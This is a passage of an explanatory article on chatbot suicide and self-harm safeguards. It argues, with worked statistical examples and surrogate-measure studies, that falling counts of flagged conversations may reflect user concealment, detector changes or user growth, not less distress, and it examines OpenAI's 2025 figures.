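# Why falling counts of flagged self-harm chats may not show that chatbot safeguards work

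## What chatbot safeguards do and how risky conversations are counted

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI, are general-purpose products. People use them for homework, coding and writing letters, and some users also say they want to die. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer written for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites data suggesting that up to one in eight American adolescents have turned to chatbots for mental health support.

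Companies try to make such conversations safer by training the model that writes the replies and by adding protections around it. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and to answer with sympathy, according to its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). The protections around the model are called system-layer safeguards, and they include detectors, switches to another model, crisis messages, parental alerts and age limits. OpenAI published that document on 26 August 2025, the same week that the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself sued the company, a case described in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Most of the system-layer safeguards now in use date from the following fifteen months.

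### From a message to a flag

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that everyone would be better off without her. While the chatbot prepares a reply, a second program checks her message. Anthropic described its version in December 2025 as a classifier, a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further help could be useful. A classifier typically gives text a score that reflects roughly how closely it resembles the examples of risk in its training data. If the score is above a threshold set by the company, the system flags the conversation as showing possible suicide or self-harm risk. If the score is below the threshold, the system takes no further action.

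Companies choose the thresholds their classifiers use, and sometimes change them. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its system had failed to block some unsafe content, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe the content was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

Companies also differ in what they want to detect. The detector in Anthropic's written protocol covers users who ask how to help somebody else in distress, and fiction with suicide as a major theme. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* says the company's detector for teenagers looks for a clear reference to hurting oneself, "even if that reference is subtle". The two companies would therefore report different numbers even if their users were identical.

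The count also depends on how much text the detector reads. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish the single message, the whole conversation, several conversations, the account, and signals from outside the service. The sentence in the example might look like a passing bad mood by itself but alarming beside an earlier message from the same user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes on earlier warning signs that a specially trained model writes and the system keeps for a limited time. A detector with access to these notes could flag conversations that it would not have flagged before, even if what users wrote had not changed.

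### What a flag sets in motion

A flag may change which model answers. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through the context for longer before it replies, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI was testing this by the end of the month. Responding to what he called "strong reactions", Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025). A distressed user might therefore get one or two answers in a different style before returning to her usual model.

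More often the user sees a crisis referral, a message urging them to contact a crisis line, a clinician or another person. ChatGPT refers Americans to the 988 line and Britons to the Samaritans. Claude displays a banner with local helplines, and Anthropic's help page adds a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking. Gemini directed the user to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, according to Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison of policies in force in February 2026. Clinicians would not treat these responses as equivalent. Saltz and Leibowicz also note that telling someone to call a number is not a safety plan, and that a "warm handoff", in which a provider personally connects the patient to the next source of care, has worked better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

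The most consequential step is to alert another person. OpenAI began alerting parents on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), parent and teenager must first link their accounts. When the system detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers examines the case. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. OpenAI acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms, but said it preferred sending them to staying silent.

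OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a counterpart for adults, launched on 7 May 2026. A user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. After a flag, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation with them directly. Reviewers then examine the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. In July 2026, Meta introduced alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Meta says its staff check every flagged chat before an alert goes out and alert the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous. Google appears to be planning a similar feature. Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*,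 found text for it in the code of Google's Android app in November, though this does not show that the feature has been released.

These safeguards can fail at any step. A parent who never linked accounts gets no alert. *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes the reporter's trouble locating the Trusted Contact setting. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on alerts that never came.

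Chatbot companies still mostly don't involve emergency services. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. A month later, it was working out when it might contact emergency services about a teenager in imminent danger if it could not reach the parents. Meta is building a way to contact emergency services about both adults and teenagers.

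### Safeguards that act on users

Other measures apply before a user writes anything worrying. In January 2026 OpenAI began to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used, including the account's age, when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get tighter limits on several kinds of content, including depictions of self-harm, and the system applies the stricter settings when it is unsure. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie. Since 18 August 2026 OpenAI has automatically placed users in a separate teen version, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), if it estimates that they are under 18 or they give their age as 13 to 17.

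Other safeguards aim to limit time spent chatting. ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks during long sessions in August 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* announced more frequent reminders for teenagers. Parents with linked accounts can also set quiet hours when the service is unavailable.

Some companies keep minors out. Anthropic requires users of Claude.ai to be 18, and when a user mentions being younger, a classifier flags the account for staff to review and close if they confirm the age. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan, 2025). The limit applied from 25 November, according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety.

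These measures change who is counted and for how long. If quiet hours lock a teenager out at midnight, she cannot have a flagged conversation then. She may be asleep or having that conversation somewhere else, and the company's records look the same either way.

### Recall and precision

A detector's recall is the share of risky conversations that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are actually risky. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises recall and reduces precision. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has to tolerate false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

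For example, suppose a hypothetical service has a million conversations in a week, of which one in a thousand is truly risky. Its detector catches 90% of the risky ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest.

| | Truly risky | Not risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. Eleven in twelve flags are false even though the detector is good, because harmless conversations are so common that 1% of them is far more than 90% of the risky ones. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are risky, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged, then precision equals *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than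 the first, so precision is low.

Raising the threshold for flagging a conversation can reduce total flags far more than a real drop in risk does. If the number of truly risky conversations halves, from 1,000 to 500, total flags fall by only 4%, from 10,890 to 10,445. If users' behavior stays the same but engineers raise the threshold, so that recall falls to 70% and only 0.1% of harmless conversations are flagged, total flags fall by 84%, to 1,699.

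Human reviewers can remove false flags before an alert goes to a parent, but they can't catch risky conversations that the detector missed. Even measuring recall is laborious, because someone has to search the unflagged conversations for misses. In the example, about one in 9,900 of those is risky, so a reviewer sampling at random would read about 9,900 chats, on average, to find one miss.

"Truly risky" can mean only that a competent reader would judge the conversation to show risk, since nobody can say with any certainty who will attempt suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. They add that a person can move towards crisis and back within a single conversation.

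### Four figures that are easily confused

Company reports contain several similar-sounding figures. The *share of users flagged* is the proportion of people active in some period, usually a week, who had at least one flagged conversation. The *share of messages flagged* is the proportion of all messages that were flagged. Someone who sends fifty despairing messages in a week counts once in the user figure and fifty times in the message figure. The message figure also falls if other people send more messages about other topics. OpenAI published both figures in October 2025 but used different criteria. The user figure covered conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure covered explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so readers can't sensibly derive one from the other.

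The *share of replies that meet the company's policy* measures the chatbot's conduct, so it could reach 100% even as users became more distressed. It also depends heavily on which replies the company grades. OpenAI reports results for live traffic and for test conversations chosen for their difficulty, and it cautions that error rates on the test conversations do not represent ordinary use. Anthropic runs its tests without the standing instructions that Claude receives before every real chat, to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. Those scores describe the model but leave out the effect of the banner and anything else around the model.

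The last measure is the *number of referrals or alerts sent*, which counts the company's actions. It rises when more families link accounts, and people who see a helpline banner may not call. Some referral counts also come from outside chatbots. The more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services that Meta reported for 2025 arose from its work on Facebook and Instagram, not from chats with Meta AI.

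All four are on-platform metrics, which means they are computed only from what happens inside one company's service. They do not capture some of the ways users can respond to a safeguard. In displacement, the safeguard leads a user to take a risky conversation to another chatbot, website or person, or to talk to no one. In rewording, the user expresses the same distress in indirect or coded language that a detector is less likely to flag. In concealment, the user keeps using the service but does not mention the distress.

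The alerts give users an obvious motive for all three. The text that Schenck found in Google's code would tell teenagers in advance that Gemini will notify a parent if it detects talk of self-harm, and Schenck wondered whether the notice might stop them from raising the subject at all. Adults have a similar worry. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, fear of involuntary hospitalization already leads many people to hide suicidal thoughts from those who might help.

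## How flagged conversations can fall while harm stays the same

The number of flags that a company records in a month depends partly on how many people are in distress. It also depends on whether those people bring their distress to the company's chatbot, how plainly they describe it and how well the detector reads them. Counting each person once:

flags = people in distress × share who raise it on this service × (share who speak openly × recall for open speech + share who speak indirectly × recall for indirect speech) + false flags

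The number of flagged conversations is *F* = *Ds*(*oa* + (1 − *o*)*b*) + *E*, where *D* is the number of people in distress, *s* is the share of them who raise it on the service, *o* is the share of those people who speak openly, *a* and *b* are the detector's recall for open and indirect speech, and *E* is the number of false flags. Displacement and concealment lower *s*, and rewording lowers *o*. Retraining the detector or moving its threshold changes *a*, *b* and *E*.

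Companies publish *F*, or *F* divided by the number of users, and nobody can work out six unknowns from one number. The public mostly wants to know about *D*, but even *D* doesn't measure harm itself, since a good reply might save someone's life without making distress any less common.

### A 42% fall with no less distress

Suppose a million people are in distress. The other figures in this example are invented. Before a new safeguard is introduced, 400,000 of them (40%) mention their distress to the chatbot, 75% of them openly and the rest indirectly. The detector flags 80% of the 300,000 who speak openly and 20% of the 100,000 who speak indirectly. That is 240,000 people plus 20,000, or 260,000 in all.

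The company then starts alerting relatives, for example, and some users change what they say. Now 30% raise the subject, and only half of those do so openly. The unchanged detector flags 120,000 of the 150,000 people who speak openly and 30,000 of the 150,000 who speak indirectly. True flags have fallen by 42%, to 150,000, although a million people are still in distress.

Neither reaction has to be dramatic to reduce flags substantially. The drop in the share who raise the subject would alone cut true flags by 25%, and the drop in openness would alone cut them by 23%. The drop in openness also lowers the detector's overall recall from 65% to 50%, even though its recall for each kind of speech stays the same. A company that kept testing its detector on a fixed set of old conversations would not notice this fall in recall.

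False flags make the fall look smaller. If the detector also wrongly flags 80,000 people in both periods, the total falls by 32%, from 340,000 to 230,000, and precision drops from 76% to 65%. The company's reviewers would see more false alarms for every real case and might reasonably conclude that the detector had got worse.

Very different events could produce the same 150,000 true flags. In every row below, recall for indirect speech stays at 20%.

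| What happened | People in distress | Share who raise it | Share of those who speak openly | Recall for open speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress fell by 42% | 577,000 | 40% | 75% | 80% |
| Users left or concealed | 1,000,000 | 23% | 75% | 80% |
| Users reworded | 1,000,000 | 40% | 29% | 80% |
| The detector got worse at open speech | 1,000,000 | 40% | 75% | 43% |
| Some users left or concealed, others reworded | 1,000,000 | 30% | 50% | 80% |
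| The same, while distress rose by 20% | 1,200,000 | 25% | 50% | 80% |

Flags can also rise while distress falls. Suppose the number of people in distress drops by 10%, to 900,000, but users trust the service more, so half of those in distress raise the subject and 80% of that half speak openly. True flags would then rise by 18%, to 306,000.

That rise would be good news if, as *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues, turning to a chatbot in a crisis is itself a way of seeking help. The paper reports a survey of 53 American adults who had done this. A third had feared that other people would judge them, and 26% had not wanted to burden anyone. If people like this say more to a chatbot because it treats them well, the number of flagged conversations rises, and a company that judged its safeguards by that number might withdraw one that was working.

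### New users and new detectors

Companies often publish a rate, which can fall simply because the denominator grows. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, the number that Ajmani and colleagues cite, that is 1.2 million people. If another 200 million people joined and none of them mentioned suicide, the rate would fall by a fifth, to 0.12%, while the same 1.2 million people kept having these conversations. The rate would still fall if that number rose to 1.3 million, which is 0.13% of a billion users.

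A new detector makes counts even harder to compare over time, because the counts before and after the change measure different things. When OpenAI published its estimates, it warned that they might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods, and that later figures might not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

Something similar happened with posts on Facebook in 2020. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*, the company took action on 5 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the next quarter and 911,000 in the one after that, a fall of 82% in six months. Facebook did not present this as a fall in self-harm. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company had sent its reviewers home in March and relied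 more on automated tools. With fewer reviewers, it acted on fewer posts (quoted in The Next Web, 2020). The shortage probably weakened both review and detection, because people both review suicide and self-injury content and help improve the detectors, according to Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020). Still, the explanation fits the second drop better than the first, since the reviewers were at work for at least two months of the quarter in which the count fell by two-thirds.

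A company can keep changes to its detector from distorting the trend by measuring violations separately. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this. Each day the system draws a random sample of the posts that users saw, and a language model labels them according to a written policy. Human experts check some of the labels. Pinterest's enforcement detectors only help choose the sample. The system picks high-scoring posts more often but gives each of them less weight, so the estimate still represents everything that users saw. Pinterest can therefore change its enforcement thresholds without changing the measured rate.

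Labels contain errors too. If *θ* is the true rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless items that the labeler wrongly marks, the measured rate is *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*). Dobi and colleagues give an example in which one view in a thousand breaks a policy and the labeler wrongly marks one harmless view in a thousand. At 90% recall, if violations halved, the measured rate would fall by only 24%.

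Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for this with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which subtracts *f* from the measured rate and divides the result by *r* − *f*. But the recall figure has to be current. In the worked example, an analyst who divided the 150,000 later flags by the old recall of 65% would conclude that 231,000 people had raised their distress on the service, when the true number was 300,000.

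### Traces in the company's logs

Some of these explanations leave evidence in a company's own records. A change of detector is the easiest to spot because flags jump or drop among all kinds of users on the day engineers release the new version. The company can also run both versions on the same conversations to measure the difference. A detector or alert system that never worked is harder to spot, because its low count can be mistaken for a low number of self-harm conversations. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* received no alerts after discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts.

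To find rewording, someone has to read conversations the detector did not flag. In the worked example, the number of people who raise their distress and are missed by the detector rises only from 140,000 before the safeguard to 150,000 afterwards, so a reviewer who labels random chats by hand would find hardly more misses than before. But misses rise from 35% to 50% of all the people who raise their distress, and the company will see this only if it compares the number of people missed with the number caught.

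Reading random conversations is slow, and the usual way to speed it up works least well for coded language. Pinterest's method of favoring high-scoring posts raised the share of violations in its samples by 6 to 11 times. A conversation in coded language would probably score low, so a sample drawn this way would contain few of them. The weighting corrects for that on average, but the estimates become less certain. When Dobi and colleagues simulated risk scores that had become worse at separating violations from harmless posts, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth, but the margin of error grew by up to 63%. The labeler must also recognize the coded language, so a model that misses the same conversations as the detector would not help. A chatbot company would also be reading private conversations, including many in which nobody is in trouble, whereas Pinterest samples posts that users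 have already seen.

Users who leave may appear in the data as accounts that become inactive soon after a crisis referral. Human crisis services can detect departures more easily. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025) studied conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free text-message counseling service. Its counselors follow a protocol when somebody stops replying, so the researchers could find abandoned conversations by searching for phrases such as "haven't heard from you" in the counselor's last message. A chatbot usually writes only when the user does, so its logs tend to lack such a message.

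Users can stop replying for many different reasons. Ajmani and colleagues asked respondents what they did after talking to the chatbot. About 22% used a coping skill it had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or other peer, and 16% went to sleep. Nobody reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One respondent became frustrated with those recommendations, gave up and went to bed. In the log, that conversation could look the same as one that ended because the user closed the app to phone a therapist.

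A company could still learn something from accounts that became inactive, for example if many more did so after a referral than after other conversations of similar severity. But many people who take a risky conversation elsewhere will stay active on their account, using it for homework or work emails.

Flagged conversations can fall because users start hiding their distress. If a woman who used to write about wanting to die now asks only for recipes, she may have recovered, or she may have learned what happens when she brings it up. Labeling her chats by hand can't show which, because any remaining distress isn't in the text. Sometimes there is no sign of it elsewhere either. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

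### Bounds on what a fall can mean

We can know something about the unknowns without knowing their exact values. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, worked on the same kind of problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when few people had taken a test and the tests missed some infections. Suppose 10% of a population takes a test and a fifth of those test positive. If there are no false positives, at least 2% of the population is infected. The true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 100%, because everyone who tested negative or wasn't tested might also be infected.

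Stoye narrows the range first by assuming that the test's recall is between 70% and 95%. In the example this barely helps, and the infection rate could still be as high as 93%. He then assumes that infected people are at least as likely as others to get tested, without assuming how much more likely. This lowers the upper limit to 29%. Applied to real data, even the weakest of his new bounds were enough to show by mid-April 2020 that the infection was killing a much larger share of those infected in Italy than influenza does. He also mentions that one might have to allow for infected people being less likely to get tested where testing carries a stigma, which seems closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

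The same reasoning applies to flags. In the worked example, the detector flags 26% of all distressed people before the safeguard. If an analyst knows only that rate and the later count of 150,000 flags, the number of distressed people in the later period could be anywhere from 150,000 to many millions. If she also assumes that the safeguard made nobody more forthcoming and that the detector did not improve, then the detector flags at most 26% of distressed people in the later period, so there must be at least 577,000 of them. Distress could therefore have fallen by at most 42%, the same percentage as flags. People who read the company's chart will tend to take that maximum as the best estimate.

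More data narrows the range further. Suppose the company labels random chats by hand and puts the later recall between 45% and 55%. Then between 273,000 and 333,000 people raised their distress on the service. Suppose also that a survey finds that 25% to 35% of distressed people do so. The number in distress must then lie between 779,000 and 1.33 million, a change of between a 22% fall and a 33% rise. This range rules out a 42% fall in distress, but it doesn't show that distress fell. To show that, the lower end of the survey's range would have to be above a third. The company can improve its estimate of recall by labeling more chats, but it needs data from outside its logs to estimate the share of distressed people who raise it on the service.

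The hand labels are also imperfect, so recall measured against them is uncertain. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the narrowest limits that can be put on prevalence when a test has been checked against an imperfect reference, and shows that repeated testing gives a series of these limits over time. For chatbots, this would mean publishing a range for each month instead of a single figure. If the ranges for two months overlap, the true prevalence may not have changed.

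### Surrogate measures

Flags are a surrogate measure, an easily recorded count that companies and the public are tempted to use in place of deaths and injuries. Medical researchers have long used surrogates, with good and bad results, and *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives an example of each. American regulators approved the diabetes drug Jardiance because it lowered blood glucose, and two years later results showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. Regulators also approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it cleared plaque from the brain, but it did not help patients, and the manufacturer withdrew it.

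The worst known failure of a surrogate involved drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected that drugs which suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. The investigators first gave patients a drug, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats it suppressed to receive a drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the comparison. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 of the patients on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

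Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and people with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the arrhythmia drugs as its example. This is only one trial, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for applying its results to kinds of heart disease it never studied. Crisis messages are even further from what it studied. But the trial does show that a strong link between a surrogate and an outcome is not enough to conclude that a treatment that improves the surrogate will improve the outcome.

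*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions, proposed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging whether a surrogate is likely to mislead. Here the surrogate is the number of flagged conversations, and the treatment is the safeguard. The first question is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A safeguard might do this if someone who gets a helpline number instead of an answer feels dismissed. The second is whether a common cause might explain the link between the surrogate and the outcome. A bad winter for the economy could raise both flags and suicides, and then a safeguard that lowered flags would have no effect on suicides. The third is whether the treatment might change the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others. A parental alert could silence teenagers who were only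 venting about a bad day while the few in real danger carried on as before, so flags would fall sharply but deaths would stay the same.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, people with better surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes. Second, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate. Third, among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment must do at least as well as those who didn't. Displacement, rewording and concealment threaten the third condition. In the worked example, 740,000 distressed people have no flag before the safeguard and 850,000 have none after it, so the absence of a flag has become a weaker sign that a person is all right.

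Researchers can check these conditions only where they have recorded both the surrogate and the outcome. Hsiao and colleagues stress that a surrogate that worked in one study may fail in the next, because its relationship to the outcome can change. If a company showed that flags closely tracked hospital visits in 2025 and then introduced alerts in 2026, it would have to show that they still did. Averages can also conceal harm to individuals. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues on what share of individuals might be harmed while their surrogate looks favorable.

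### When a count becomes a target

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programs in the same decade. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Burglars caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by also confessing to unsolved burglaries, quite possibly including some they hadn't committed.

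Pressure inside a company can lower the number of flagged conversations even if everyone there is honest. An engineer who wants to spare parents false alarms will raise the threshold for flagging, and a policy team may adopt a narrower definition of what to flag because the old one was vague.

Users matter more, because they write the text that the detector checks, and alerts give them a reason to avoid being flagged. By Goodhart's reasoning, the link between flags and distress should weaken once alerts begin, which is the point around which people want to compare the figures.

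Campbell noticed that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the voting returns, even though officials took far greater precautions to keep the voting honest. He thought the public was right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes, while until recently hardly anything had depended on the census. Pinterest's measurement labels similarly never lead to action against a post or a user. A chatbot company could also estimate distress from a random sample of conversations that triggers no action. This would remove some of the pressure on its staff but less of the pressure on users, because users who fear an alert will hide their distress in the sampled conversations too.

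### What counts are good for

Counts are available the next morning and cost little. At Pinterest, replacing human reviewers with a language model made labeling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper, with decisions of similar quality. In the typical setups Dobi and colleagues report, the system can reliably detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%, and it alerts an employee when the rate moves by more than a set amount. Because labeling errors tend to push the estimate of a rare event upwards, they check the most influential cases by hand before believing a sudden rise.

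For a chatbot company, sudden falls are at least as important. Distress among hundreds of millions of people does not halve overnight, and the way they talk probably doesn't change that fast either. If flags drop by half in a day, something has broken, and the company can look for the fault the same day. A count is therefore good for detecting sudden faults, even if it is a poor measure of harm. It is much less useful for slow changes, because a drift of 1% or 2% a month could come from any of the unknowns in the formula.

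A company can also argue that fewer flagged conversations are what it wants. The clinicians and advocates whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed considered contact with other people essential in a crisis, and 38% of the survey's respondents went on to contact a professional or a peer. One respondent described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" until morning, when they could call a therapist. If a safeguard led more people to seek that contact sooner, a smaller share would raise their distress on the service, and flags would fall.

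It is uncertain how often this happens, because the 53 respondents found the survey through a mental health charity and each described one memorable episode. People who had come to serious harm were also unlikely to be among them. A company that wants credit for sending users to human help would have to ask some of those users later whether they reached it.

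## What the companies' own figures show

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how much it had reduced the rate of bad replies to them. It had recently updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. It gave the same kinds of figures for severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, and for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

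| | Suicide and self-harm | Psychosis, mania and similar | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.15% | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Fall in replies short of OpenAI's policy, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with the older GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Score on automated test, previous and new GPT-5 | 77%, 91% | 27%, 92% | 50%, 97% |

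The only figures that fell were rates of bad replies. OpenAI gave single estimates of the shares of users and messages showing signs of distress, with no earlier values, so readers can't tell from the disclosure whether distress was rising or falling, even among ChatGPT users.

### A single weekly estimate

The user figure for suicide made headlines, such as ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. But a weekly figure can't be converted into a yearly one. Over a year, 1.2 million people a week adds up to about 62 million person-weeks. Those might be the same 1.2 million people every week, or many times that number once or twice each. A later fall in the weekly figure is also harder to interpret, because if everyone who talked about suicide every week began doing so every other week, the weekly share would halve while just as many people were affected.

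OpenAI gives no margin of error and does not say whether it subtracted false flags. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 each week, a third of the 0.15% would be false flags. OpenAI cautions that when conversations are this rare, small differences in how it measures them can significantly change the result.

The company warned that its estimates might change materially with new definitions and methods, and also as "our user population's behavior changes". It didn't say which changes it meant, but the phrase would cover users who leave, reword what they say or keep quiet. A company that later reported a lower figure would therefore need to explain why changed behavior wasn't the cause.

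ChatGPT's user population is also changing. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites an earlier OpenAI post reporting that, by May 2025, ChatGPT's adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. OpenAI's October figures are worldwide, with no breakdown by country or language. If its detector works better in English than in Amharic, the measured rate will drop as more Ethiopians join, even if they are just as distressed as other users.

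### What fell by 65%

The 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm is a reduction in how often ChatGPT's replies fell short of OpenAI's detailed guides to how the chatbot should behave in sensitive conversations, which include directing people to crisis helplines. OpenAI estimated the change from the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. It credits both the improved model and additional safeguards, and doesn't separate their effects.

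It also doesn't give the starting rate. Out of a million messages, about 500 would show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If ChatGPT had been answering 20% of those badly, a 65% cut would reduce bad replies from 100 to 35. If it had been answering 2% badly, the same cut would reduce them from 10 to 3 or 4. Both would be improvements, but without the starting rate, readers can't tell how many bad replies vulnerable people still get.

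The failure rate in live traffic can also fall because some users leave. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 risky conversations, of which 200 are difficult and 800 are straightforward. The chatbot mishandles 20% of the difficult ones and 2.5% of the others, for 60 failures, or 6%. If half of the people with difficult conversations then leave, 40 failures remain among 900 conversations, or 4.4%. The failure rate has dropped by about a quarter, although the chatbot has not changed and the people who left came from the group it served worst.

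OpenAI's automated test avoids this problem because users can't drop out of a fixed set of conversations. In more than 1,000 challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 77% for the previous GPT-5 to 91% for the new one. Failures therefore fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%, which is close to the 65% drop measured in live traffic. Departures alone would be unlikely to produce such a match, so the model probably did get better at following the policy.

 

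The test results and live measurements agree less closely for the other two problems. On the psychosis and mania test, failures fell by 89%, but in live traffic the company measured a 65% cut. A test score is therefore only a rough guide to how much a model will improve in ordinary use.

The 91% figure is an even worse guide to how often the model fails. The test conversations were unusually hard, and OpenAI graded each reply on several safety conditions, so the remaining 9% is neither an everyday failure rate nor a count of missing helpline numbers. ABC7 News misread it as the share of the time that ChatGPT fails to direct people to crisis helplines. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because failure was likely.

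In a separate check, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies across the three problems, 630 of them about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. However, they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

How good 74% agreement is depends on how many replies the clinicians approved. Two clinicians who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time, so 74% would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be only slightly better than chance. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but doesn't publish the approval rates needed to check.

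Random disagreement of this kind tends to make two models look more alike than they are, so it can't explain away the improvement, and the true reduction may be larger than 52%. A shared preference among the raters would be more worrying. Some of the clinicians who advised OpenAI wrote ideal replies and some rated the models' replies, but the company doesn't say how many did both. Someone who helped write an ideal reply may well favor a model that imitates it.

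None of these ratings covers what users did next. In October 2025, OpenAI reported no follow-up of users, so its figures can't show whether fewer people hurt themselves or more reached a doctor or a friend.

### The first report on teenagers

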